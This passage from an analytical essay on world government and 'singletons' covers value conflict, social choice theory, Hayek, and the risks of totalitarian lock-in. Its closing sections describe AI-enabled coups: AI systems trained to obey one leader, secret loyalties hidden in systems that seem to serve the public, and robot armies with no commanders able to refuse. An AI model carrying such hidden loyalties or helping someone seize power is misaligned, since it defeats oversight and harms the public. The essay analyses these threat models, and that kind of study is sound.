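Hanson is unconvinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that members of a team usually share values much more closely than members of a nation, which suggests that sharing values gets harder as a group grows. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change. Resetting everyone would prevent this but would also slow innovation. If one copy learned surgery and another learned to build bridges, it might be impossible to combine their skills in one mind, and a generalist would be worse than a specialist at each job. Hanson thinks that property rights and contracts would bring most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, a copy could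 agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

A singleton can tolerate some waste because it has no rivals, so these drawbacks would matter much less to it than to a superorganism with more flexible rivals. It also wouldn't have to reset everyone. If only the soldiers and inspectors were short-lived copies, surgeons and engineers could go on learning. The inspectors would still need to keep up with criminals' new methods, so someone would have to train a new version from time to time and test its loyalty again.

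Shulman sees superorganisms as both a solution and a danger. They could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Competition might also give emulations quite inhuman values before any singleton formed. Anyone who regards the copies as people may doubt that human values are flourishing in a society that deletes billions of them.

### Organisations with nothing to fear

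Even a loyal staff can run a government badly. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, the transcript of an online conversation, one speaker proposes that nobody should settle other planets until a world government can manage the colonies. The other replies that large organisations drift towards dysfunction and that only competition keeps them working. This speaker predicts that a world government would decline until it was barely competent enough not to destroy itself, and would then collapse when two crises came at once.

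A rough calculation shows how much this loss of reserves could matter. Suppose a government faces five kinds of crisis, such as famine and plague, and each has an independent 2% chance of striking in any year. A government that can cope with only one crisis at a time will last about 260 years on average, while one that can cope with two will last about 12,900.

Hanson describes how such a decline might happen in *Will World Government Rot?*. Programmers add features to software and adapt it to new machines haphazardly, so separate parts come to depend on one another. Changes become more and more expensive, and eventually someone throws the program away and writes a new one. Laws become tangled in a similar way, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with very few firms innovate much less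 than industries with many.

Some systems keep improving. Life on Earth has kept spreading into new environments, although every organism dies. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like the living world or more like a single organism, and he leaves the question open. He wonders whether keeping the government simple, with few parts that depend on each other, would be enough to prevent decay.

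His examples suggest that the key factor is replacement, since new organisms, firms and programs take over when old ones wear out. A singleton could replace its own departments, but no outsider could take over if the singleton itself wore out.

A commenter on *A Brief Chat on World Government* doubted that foreign rivals keep governments stable. The commenter argued that the US government would be much the same if no other country could compete with it, because the forces that keep it stable are internal. The post's author replied that the US states would then have less reason to stay together and would probably split up eventually. Both views are speculative because no country without competitors has existed.

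### How long states have lasted

The historical evidence is mixed. Samuel Arbesman published a study of 41 ancient empires in 2011, and Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reproduces the data. The Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia lasted about 30 years, Elam lasted about 1,000, and the average was about 220. Arbesman found that the lifespans roughly fit an exponential curve, on which the share of empires surviving for t years is e^(−t/220). An empire on this curve will eventually fall, but its risk of ending stays at about 0.45% a year however old it gets.

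Marten Scheffer and colleagues came to a different conclusion in 2023. They analysed 324 premodern states with methods normally used to study how people's risk of death changes with age. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the study, reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the same pattern appeared in a second database of 291 political units and in the data without dynasties, which often end in disputes over succession.

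Scheffer's team suggest growing inequality, environmental damage and conflict among elites as possible causes. On this view, a drought or an invasion may end a state, but whether the state survives depends on its internal condition. Hanson later added the study to his post as further evidence of rot.

Gaps in the records could also produce this pattern. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that states which collapsed early may have left too few traces for anyone to count them. Suppose that every state has the same risk at every age, that the average state lasts 200 years, and that the chance of historians knowing about a state which lasted t years is

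1 − e^(−t/100).

Within 50 years, 22% of all states would end, but only 7% of recorded states would. The risk of ending among recorded states would appear to start at zero, climb to about 90% of its true level by year 200, and then flatten. Scheffer's team found a risk curve with much the same shape.

When Wand fitted a model of this kind to the two databases, it matched the first about as well as Scheffer's model did and the second slightly less well. He says he isn't trying to refute the original study.

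Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, studied 168 empires from the past five thousand years and again found that they did not become more likely to fall as they got older. The average empire lasted 298 years. If the risk of falling stayed constant with age, about six should have lasted more than a thousand years, and five did. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also reports a constant risk.

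The results may depend on what counts as an ending. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that an end date in the database of states may mark a total collapse, a change of government such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. For a singleton, a coup would be vastly different from a collapse, because the new rulers would inherit all its power.

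Even a constant risk of collapse would do little to help the case for a singleton. At 0.3% to 0.5% a year, it is thousands of times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. But the data don't show that rivals keep governments from decaying, since these empires had neighbours and fell anyway. Ciliberti suspects that large empires usually fell to a rare outside shock, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, and no foreign army could invade a world government. To find out whether safety from rivals causes decay, historians would have to compare states with many strong neighbours to states with few.

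We can infer even less from this evidence about an order run by AI. Copies that return to a saved state every night can't easily form a wealthy elite or fight over succession. But growing complexity might be at least as much of a problem for a government of machines as for a human one, since Hanson's clearest example of rot is software.

### Rivalry inside the body

An animal's body is a large society of cells that limits competition among them. A human has about 10^14 cells, and natural selection favours any cell that outgrows its neighbours, even if the result is cancer. According to *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*, functioning animals couldn't emerge until evolution had produced ways to suppress this selection.

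Some competition remains among the cells of a body. *Cancer as a disease of old age* describes how healthy cells in a developing fruit fly detect weaker neighbours and engulf them. Flies age early when this competition breaks down and live longer when it is stronger.

*How and why does aging occur?* explains that competition between cells may remove failing ones, or may favour cheats that multiply at the body's expense. Stopping cells from dividing would not solve this, because the body needs new cells to repair itself. *Fisher Information and the Dynamics of Multicellular Ageing* notes that this renewal creates opportunities for harmful mutations.

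Bodies eventually fail, but they can keep trillions of cells cooperating for decades without an outside threat. This is evidence against the idea that parts cooperate only when an enemy forces them to. However, animals evolved their controls through natural selection, as bodies that controlled their cells badly left fewer offspring. A singleton would be the only one of its kind, so it would have to design its controls instead of inheriting them. Unlike an animal, it could inspect its parts and keep backups.

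### Would managed rivalry bring competitive constraint back?

A singleton might deliberately let its parts compete. The sceptic in *A Brief Chat on World Government* imagines a coordinating body above a collection of small states that compete fiercely, ideally only in economics, culture and athletics.

Economic competition could bring back what the singleton was supposed to remove. Suppose two provinces start with equal budgets, but one takes every Sunday off and so produces a seventh less for the same money. If the singleton divides each year's budget in proportion to the previous year's output, that province's share falls from 50% to about 18% in ten years. Eventually it must give up its Sundays or see its share shrink to almost nothing.

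The authority could instead divide nine-tenths of the money equally and award only the last tenth by results. The leisurely province's share would then settle at about 49.6%, slightly below half, and its people could keep their Sundays off for as long as they liked.

Such small prizes might not keep officials honest. Few governors would take on a corrupt department to win back 0.4% of the budget. The authority could make failure hurt officials more than residents by dismissing the governors of the worst-run province without cutting its budget. Officials would then have to compete to govern well, while residents could still live as they pleased.

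Somebody would have to decide which province was worst run. One commenter on the conversation recalled that the Soviet authorities never got the quantity of real goods to match the quantity on paper, because they couldn't detect every trick. A singleton might have better inspectors, but its highest judges would have no competitors, so rivalry among the provinces couldn't stop decay at the top. The provinces would also need enough independence to try different methods, but more independence would make it easier for one of them to build up the power to challenge the centre.

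## Can one authority make room for values that conflict?

A singleton needs a standard for comparing its provinces before it can identify the worst-run one. If one province has the safest streets and another the most leisure, people who weigh safety and leisure differently will rank them differently. Alexander's Gardener has the same problem on a larger scale, because its job of optimising for human values assumes that those values add up to a single target.

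### Goods that conflict

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all genuine goods, and that people often have to give up some of one to get more of another. Philosophers call this view value pluralism. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering language models towards chosen values, defines it as the view that several moral values exist, can conflict, and don't reduce to one master value.

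Wealth would not remove these conflicts. A judge who lets a repentant thief go free shows mercy, but treats that thief better than the one who got six months last week for the same crime. No amount of wealth would let the judge give one thief both a full sentence and a pardon. A pluralist can still support a ban on torture, and Berlin didn't conclude that every choice is acceptable.

People choose between conflicting values every day, so one could argue that they must have some rate of exchange between them. Philosophers test this with small improvements. Suppose someone thinks a career in music would be no better and no worse than a career in law. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for lawyers should make law the better choice. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that the two careers can't be ranked on a common scale. A critic can answer that the person is unsure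 which career is better, and that $100 is too little to remove the doubt.

A singleton would face a problem whether or not Berlin is right. If he is, there is no single best future to aim at, and the singleton would have to invent its own weights for conflicting values. If he is wrong, it would still have to find the correct weights while its citizens disagreed about them.

### Two readers and one book

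The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that giving people what they want can conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty. A ruler who tries to do so may therefore still have to weigh one value against another.

Sen thought people should have the final say over some private matters, such as the colour of their own walls, even if a majority would prefer another colour. His condition of "minimal liberalism" requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. He also assumed the weak Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one outcome to another if everybody does.

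In his example, Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Lewd would like to read the book, but would like it even more if Prude had to read it instead. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
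| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

A planner now tries to rank the three outcomes from society's point of view:

- Whether Lewd reads or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
- Whether Prude reads or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
- Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so it must rank higher.

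The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the planner picks, another ranks above it. Sen proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can handle every possible set of preferences, avoid such cycles, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy minimal liberalism all at once.

One way to resolve the conflict is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, several economists have shown that the conflict disappears if people's preferences are suitably tolerant. But somebody has to decide which matters are private, and some meddlesome preferences are admirable, such as wanting the neighbours not to beat their dog. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds the same conflict in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting preferences does not easily resolve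 it there either.

Lewd and Prude could also make a deal in which Prude promises to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. They would need some way to check that Prude had really read it, which might mean watching him in his study. The philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla reports that Hun Chung proved in 2019 that, under more sophisticated assumptions, rights can again conflict with unanimous preferences.

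Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, gave a different answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that rights should settle certain questions before society ranks its options, rather than count in the ranking. Society may then choose only among the options that remain. In the example, Prude decides not to read and Lewd decides to read, which leaves the planner nothing to decide. Both would have preferred another outcome, but nobody has wronged either of them. Under Nozick's approach, people won't always get what they unanimously prefer, but in this case the loss seems small.

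### Farm, forest or town

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved a broader result in 1951. It grew out of an old puzzle about voting. Suppose three residents must decide whether a valley should become a farm, a forest or a town. From best to worst, Ana ranks the options farm, forest, town; Ben ranks them forest, town, farm; and Cleo ranks them town, farm, forest. By two votes to one, they prefer a farm to a forest, a forest to a town, and a town to a farm. Their votes form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is consistent.

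Arrow asked whether any method could do better. The method had to turn any set of individual rankings into a ranking without cycles, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options using only people's preferences between those two. No single person's preferences could always decide the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that no method meets all these conditions when there are three or more options, except in the very simplest cases.

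Putting one person in charge doesn't necessarily help, because the theorem also applies to a single mind that has to reconcile conflicting values. If prosperity, beauty and community took the places of Ana, Ben and Cleo, a ruler who went by the majority of these values could end up with the same circular ranking.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because any of its conditions can be relaxed. If people are choosing a tax rate, for instance, each probably has a favourite and likes other rates less the further they are from it. Majority voting then produces no cycles, and the median voter's favourite wins.

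Points systems also avoid cycles, but they reward dishonesty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with fifteen voters and four options, one option wins by 52 points to 51. A voter who prefers the runner-up second and the winner third can reverse the result by dishonestly ranking the runner-up first and the winner last.

A singleton could also follow a ranking that its founders fixed in advance, whatever anyone later wanted. The ranking would never produce a cycle, and no living person would be a dictator. But the singleton would refuse a change even if every citizen asked for it, so this solution is a form of lock-in.

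The most promising solution for a powerful ruler is to consider how strongly people care about the options, as well as how they rank them. If Ana would be heartbroken to lose the farm while Ben and Cleo hardly mind either way, the ruler can take that into account. Arrow thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense, but many people disagree, and future technology might make such comparisons easier. The ruler would still need a reliable measure of how much people care.

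### When a measure stops measuring

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for when people pursue it hard enough. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of teachers who drill pupils for a particular exam instead of helping them understand the subject. Similarly, if universities judge scientists by how many papers they publish, scientists may split one good paper into several poor ones.

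A more powerful singleton could make the problem worse. Suppose it measures happiness by how often people smile. Nearly every policy that produces more smiles does so by making people happier. But one policy in a million works some other way, perhaps by freezing people's faces into a grin, and produces more smiles than any policy that makes people happier. If the singleton considers 1,000 policies and chooses the one with the highest score, it has only about a 0.1% chance of choosing one of these exceptions. If it is powerful enough to consider ten million, the chance rises to 99.995%.

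A better measure would make fakes rarer, but a wider search could still find them. Searching less greedily would be safer. If the ruler picked at random from the best-scoring 1% of policies, the chance of getting a fake would be only about 1 in 10,000, however many policies there were. The ruler would give up the best honest policy, which seems a reasonable trade.

Heylighen argues more generally, from biology, that plural and even inconsistent values are a strength, because they keep intelligence adaptable in a world that nobody can fully predict. Animals have many drives, such as hunger, fear and curiosity, rather than one quantity to maximise. Each drive responds to part of a situation, and the drives hold one another in check. For example, when an animal creeping towards food hears a twig crack, fear may take over.

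This is a good reason for a ruler to have several aims. It's a weaker reason to expect those aims to be good, since animals evolved drives that helped them survive and reproduce, including the desire to dominate others. A singleton could also have many different motives while forcing everyone else to live the same way.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) applies a similar idea to society, treating freedom, minority rights and dissent as ways to detect errors, since people in different positions notice different problems. On this view, even a ruler who cared nothing for liberty should protect critics. But a ruler who protected critics only because they were useful might stop if a machine became better at finding mistakes than they were.

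### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

A ruler could have good aims and honest measures and still know too little to direct people's lives. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't gather the knowledge an economy depends on. Experts may be able to pool scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is leaving half empty or which machine is idle this afternoon. Statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in location or quality.

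Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. Suppose a tin mine closes. The first firms to notice bid for tin from other sources, and its price rises. Manufacturers elsewhere then use less tin, and makers of substitutes produce more. Thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know that a mine has closed.

The loyal staff that some writers imagine for a singleton wouldn't solve this problem. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* recounts how Hayek went beyond his mentor, Ludwig von Mises. Mises had also stressed that people in a socialist economy lacked incentives, but Hayek's argument applies even if everyone works hard for the common good.

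Far greater computing power answers part of Hayek's objection. Planners in 1945 had to rely on summaries, but a modern planner could receive every detail directly. If a singleton assigned an AI to each person, as in one proposal for preventing rebellion, those AIs could report every half-empty ship. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same result as prices do.

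Heylighen doubts that more computing would be enough, because many real situations have too many possible outcomes for anyone to examine. In chess, choosing among about 30 moves on each of 60 turns gives roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. But chess programs beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of these sequences, so a planner might also do very well without finding the perfect plan.

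His point about missing information is stronger. A computer can't reason its way to facts that nobody has recorded, and news from colonies around other stars would be years out of date. Citizens could also use their own computers to run businesses and lives too complicated for an older planner to follow.

The hardest facts to collect may be about what people want, because people often don't know themselves. Hayek wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", but a woman may be unable to say whether she would trade a larger flat for quiet Sundays until she has tried both. An AI with detailed information about her might predict her choice correctly, but if it then made the choice for her, she would lose the chance to decide, which many people value for its own sake.

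Hayek also observed that economic problems arise only because things change. A singleton that stopped all change would find planning much easier, though it would give up learning and experiment. But his argument counts only against a singleton that tries to direct everything. One that kept the peace and left prices alone could use scattered knowledge as well as any country does now.

### Enforcing a few rules and nothing more

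The main answer to all these difficulties is for the singleton to enforce limits that apply to everyone and optimise nothing further. Within those limits, people could form communities and follow whichever values they liked.

The best-known proposal for letting conflicting values coexist under one authority is in the last part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick asks the reader to imagine being able to create any world by wishing for it. The other people in that world have the same power and can leave for worlds of their own, so a tyrant's world would soon be empty. A world would last only if its members couldn't imagine a better one that others would join. Real people can't wish worlds into existence, but they can found communities and move between them. Nozick proposed that monks, communists and capitalists should each live as they thought best, as long as they didn't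 force anyone else to join them.

People with very different politics have arrived at this idea. Alexander (2014), in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, noted that Nozick saw it as the culmination of libertarian principles, while the blogger Mencius Moldbug saw a similar scheme as the culmination of conservative ones. Alexander reached it from liberal principles. In his version, a wizard reveals a chain of unknown islands, and any group large enough to support itself can settle one and make its own laws. A central government called UniGov has authority over all the islands.

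Both schemes still need a strong authority to do several jobs:

- It has to keep the peace, which means being able to defeat any community that attacks another.
- It has to protect the right to leave. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay on UniGov, argues that without this right the islands would be open to slavery and the oppression of minorities.
- It has to protect children, who didn't choose the community they were born into. Nozick thought that someone must make sure they learn what other ways of life exist.
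- It has to limit harm to outsiders, such as pollution that drifts from one island to the next.

A singleton would need its limits on growth and power as well, or one community could eventually crowd out the rest.

An authority with only a few rules may still grow large. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* objects that the central government, UniGov, would decide everything, since it taxes the islands and steps in whenever one disturbs another. The objection goes too far, because UniGov would have no reason to interfere with how an island worshipped or what it ate. But "harm to outsiders" could cover a great deal. If one island's factories warm the whole planet, UniGov must decide how much prosperity that island should give up to keep another from flooding. It then has to weigh one value against another, which framework rules were supposed to avoid.

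Communities would also compete to some extent for residents. A town of poets might have to make poetry less central to its way of life to attract a plumber. This needn't erode its values, since the town needs only enough residents to keep going and doesn't have to outgrow its neighbours.

A right to leave is worth little to someone who can't afford to use it. If a community owns everything in common, a person may leave with nothing and have to come back within a week. UniGov could pay for the journey and a few months' rent, but it would have to raise the money by taxing communities that people want to stay in.

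### What happens if residents don't care about each other?

Framework rules do not change people's values, so a community could fill up with residents who don't care about others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how changing values affects simulated communities of AI agents in *Human Values Matter*.

Each community began with 25 agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Every simulated day, the agents could exchange messages and choose one of three factories to work in. They could also give away resources or attack one another, and a successful attacker killed the victim and took everything it owned. Food was scarce because the factories could produce at most 25 units a day in total, and each agent needed about one a day to survive. If the factories had been equal in size and the agents had spread themselves evenly among them, total output would have been only about 17 units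 a day.

In 312 runs, the researchers used written instructions to strengthen or weaken one value at a time, varying the share of agents affected from none to all. They took the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of ten. When they weakened benevolence or security in every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Stressing power or excitement kept the population low, while weakening respect for tradition produced a brief boom.

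Weakening benevolence in about a quarter of the agents was enough to do serious damage, with survival changing abruptly at that point. When the researchers stressed power, the abrupt change came at about three quarters.

They also estimated how many agents a community could lose from its stable level before it was likely to collapse. An ordinary community could lose about 19, compared with about 5 when benevolence was weakened and about 11 when the desire for power was weakened. Weakening the desire for power thus made communities more fragile, even though stressing it had also been harmful. This fits Heylighen's view that motives which are dangerous alone can be useful in a mixture, but it is only one case.

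The simulation can't show whether framework rules would work, because the agents had no laws, courts or police. A rule against attacks would have prevented some of the deaths, but it wouldn't have made anyone share food, so a hungry community without kindness might have failed anyway. Zhang and colleagues note that they designed the setting as a stress test and that a richer society or one with strong institutions might behave differently. They also changed the agents' values only through prompts, which doesn't guarantee a lasting or precise change. The results are a warning about poor communities without government, and a world under a singleton would presumably have both wealth and a government.

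### Children who never want to leave

The hardest case for framework rules is a community that lets its members leave but raises its children never to want to. It might teach them that everyone outside is wicked, and give them no skills that another community could use. As adults, they would sincerely say that they were happy to stay.

Courts have already faced a mild version of this problem. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The parents feared that high school would draw their children away from the community's religious life. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the court should also have asked the children. He thought a child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut might lose the chance for good.

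Protecting only the right to leave could also favour closed communities. Suppose two communities begin with 1,000 members each. In the open one, couples have two children and 30% of the children leave. In the closed one, couples have six and only 10% leave. If nobody joins from outside, after ten generations the open community has about 28 members and the closed one more than 20 million. The singleton would have protected everyone's right to leave, but most of the population would descend from people who had learned not to use it. A limit of two children per couple would stop the growth, but the closed community would still have about 350 members, more than ten times as many as the open one.

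The authority could require every child to learn about other communities, perhaps by spending a year in one. Many would probably still go home, and their choice would mean more because they had seen an alternative. But some parents would regard that year as an attack on their beliefs. If the authority exempted them, their children would have a right to leave that they might never think of using. If it didn't, it would put the freedom to choose above the kind of faith that depends on never having doubted.

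Technology could make this choice much starker. A community that could design its children's minds might remove their ability to imagine leaving, and then no lesson or year abroad would make any difference. The singleton could ban that kind of design while still letting parents teach, persuade and set an example. This seems the most defensible line, because a child who has only heard one side can still change her mind later. To enforce the ban, the singleton would have to inspect how people make new minds and impose at least one contested view about what a good life needs.

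## What if a singleton has the wrong values or the wrong rulers?

An authority that inspects how people make new minds could do enormous harm in the wrong hands. Bostrom accepts this, and he lists several limits on the damage a bad government can do today that would not apply to a bad singleton. A country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other countries may invade or intervene. Some of its people may leave, inventions from abroad may reach those who stay, and seeing better-run countries may inspire them to demand reform or start a revolution.

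East Germany faced most of these checks in its forty-one years. About three million people left before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Those who stayed could watch West German television, and in 1990 the country joined the richer West Germany. But the same checks have failed in North Korea, which has lasted more than 75 years beside South Korea, where people speak the same language and are far richer. A world of many states gives people some protection from bad governments, though it may take a lifetime to work.

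### Nowhere else to go

The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes world government mainly because people could not leave it. He holds this view even though he supports free trade and largely open borders and considers nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world. He thinks people choose a government more carefully when they move than when they vote. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study what their government does. A family that moves to another country gets the government it picked, so it has good reason to ask about schools and taxes first.

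Governments also compete for people and firms. Somin objects that a world government could impose something like the 15% minimum tax on multinational companies proposed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and so end useful competition between tax systems. A supporter of a singleton could welcome an end to this competition, seeing it as a race to the bottom in which every country gives up revenue it would like to keep.

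Somin concedes that a world government might open borders that states now keep closed. That could give more places to live to the many people who want to emigrate today but can't get a visa. They could escape a corrupt province by moving to another, but moving wouldn't free them from the central police or from a rule that applied everywhere.

Elections would offer another remedy for as long as they lasted. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over a century, the risk would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63), not the 37% he gives, which is the chance that democracy survives. The correct figure strengthens his argument. He also thinks the yearly risk could be well above 1%, because most of the world's people have had little or no experience of liberal democracy.

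### Why tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan's worst case is totalitarianism, in which a ruling party tries to remake human nature through terror, propaganda and control of the economy. He asks whether such regimes had to be short-lived or whether we were lucky that they were.

In Caplan's view, communist regimes fell because their leaders changed, rather than because their policies didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were much better. Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Gorbachev each inherited a working system of terror and chose to use less of it. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng let Chinese farmers run their own farms again, and Gorbachev began modest reforms that he then couldn't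 control.

Contact with freer countries helped to produce such leaders by weakening officials' faith in the system. A regime could cut off that contact, as communist Albania did, but it would miss out on foreign inventions and grow weaker until its neighbours could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. It could stagnate safely, and its officials could follow the rule "avoid all change", which is much easier to apply than a rule about which changes are dangerous.

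Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. If the number of countries never falls, his estimate is 0.1%, and if it falls to one, 25%. He admits that these are guesses, but they should at least be consistent. Let q be the chance that only one country remains. If a fall in the number of countries never makes totalitarianism less likely, the overall chance must be at least

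0.25q + 0.001(1 − q),

which reaches 5% when q is about 20%. So his figures leave room for no more than a one in five chance of a single world state. Yet elsewhere in the chapter he says that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, and if that government replaces the separate countries, his overall estimate should be above 12.5%.

Other people's guesses are lower. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, puts the chance below 1% in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. None of these overall estimates is reliable. Caplan's more useful claim is that merging all countries into one would make lasting totalitarianism 250 times as likely.

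Caplan also worries about how people might come to accept a world government. The journalist Robert Wright, defending international inspectors who could search homes for anthrax, asked readers whether they would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life". Caplan replies that this compares the danger with the best kind of world government, and that people who unite in a panic may create something worse than the threat they feared. He accepts that if humanity were doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

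### When a government is too good at its job

A world government could be dangerous even if its rulers weren't cruel. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he has long worried that a world government might decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid anyone to settle other planets. But he did not find these dangers urgent, because present forms of government seem to get worse as they get larger, and a world government probably wouldn't last long.

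Hanson then noticed that one of his own ideas could remove this protection. He has spent years promoting "futarchy", a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If it worked as well as he hopes, it might run a whole world. With the right long-term goal, it could prevent civilisation from collapsing. But if people set it the goal of lasting as long as possible while keeping residents happy, it might suppress every rival and let cultural change "shrink us comfortably toward extinction".

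If every couple had 1.5 children and a generation lasted 30 years, a population of eight billion would fall to two in about 2,300 years. Nobody would have to suffer, and most people might say they were content. Normally, groups with large families would reverse the decline. But a government determined to have no rivals might see any fast-growing group as a threat, and a singleton that limits growth for good reasons would already have the means to stop that group from growing.

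The more competent a singleton is, the more good or harm it can do. If an incompetent singleton has bad aims, its decay may eventually free its subjects, but a competent one could pursue bad aims for as long as it chose.

### How rulers could stop needing people

Until now, even dictators have depended on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can desert them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research so much that a century of technological progress might happen within a decade. This could lead to a government that hardly needs human help.

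A president who loses an election might order the army to keep her in office. If the order must pass through twenty commanders, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it, she will succeed only about 1% of the time. If her army is made up of robots that all run the same AI model, there is in effect only one commander to persuade. Her chance rises to 80% if the model is as likely to refuse as a human commander, and to nearly 100% if engineers have trained it to obey her.

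Officials could resist a bad ruler by resigning, leaking documents or working slowly, but not if AI systems were doing their jobs. Workers could strike, but this would do the government little harm once machines produced almost everything. Crowds could protest in the streets, but the ruler would have cameras and police robots there. An honest government might introduce robot soldiers to save lives and AI clerks to save money, with no plan to seize power, and leave both to a less honest successor.

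Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in a 2025 article on AI-enabled coups. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* summarises three of their worries. Engineers could build AI systems that are loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. They could also hide a secret loyalty in a system that seems to serve the public, and then someone with no official position could take command of an army. And a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself, including those systems' skill at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

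Caplan didn't expect anyone to conquer the world in this way. Bostrom had suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI might allow one country to subdue the rest, and that a democratic world government might protect against this better than the present system does. Caplan answered that, with modern communications, no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to conquer the others.

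How long is enough depends on how fast economies grow. If two countries follow the same path at 3% a year and one is a year ahead, it will always be about 3% richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which growth keeps accelerating, so that an economy's size at time t is e^(t^2). A country one unit of time ahead is then larger than its rival by a factor of

e^((t+1)^2) / e^(t^2) = e^(2t+1),

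which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. The lead widens even though the country behind follows exactly the same path. The formula is only a toy, and it assumes that the laggard can't copy, steal or sabotage anything along the way. Still, it shows how a delay too short to matter today could become decisive.

The leader might not need to attack anyone. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A company that captured a thousandth of that output would have about a million times as much energy as all the sunlight falling on its competitors' countries, without taking anything they owned.

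Control could also become concentrated while elections continued as usual. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a scenario in which growth makes voters rich, so they are happy to elect whichever candidate offers the best benefits. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe. There would be no military coup to warn people. Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* explains that AI could reduce the value of human labour while giving small groups huge workforces, so most people would lose influence and a few would gain it.

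### A short hold on power

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a group that seized power this way wouldn't need to know yet how to keep it indefinitely. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in office for ten years. They use those years to find ways to stay for another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket that moves fast enough never to fall back.

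Doubling the length of each term greatly improves the leaders' chance of lasting. Suppose the first term is ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each. They then have about a 35% chance of lasting ten terms, which is more than 10,000 years, and about a 17% chance of lasting seventeen terms, which is more than a million years. If every term were ten years long, they would need to get through a thousand terms to reach 10,000 years, and their chance of doing so would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

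Power doesn't necessarily grow this way. Most rulers have had ten years in which to secure another twenty, and many failed because they grew old or a stronger rival appeared. MacAskill argues that a world government with advanced AI might avoid both problems.

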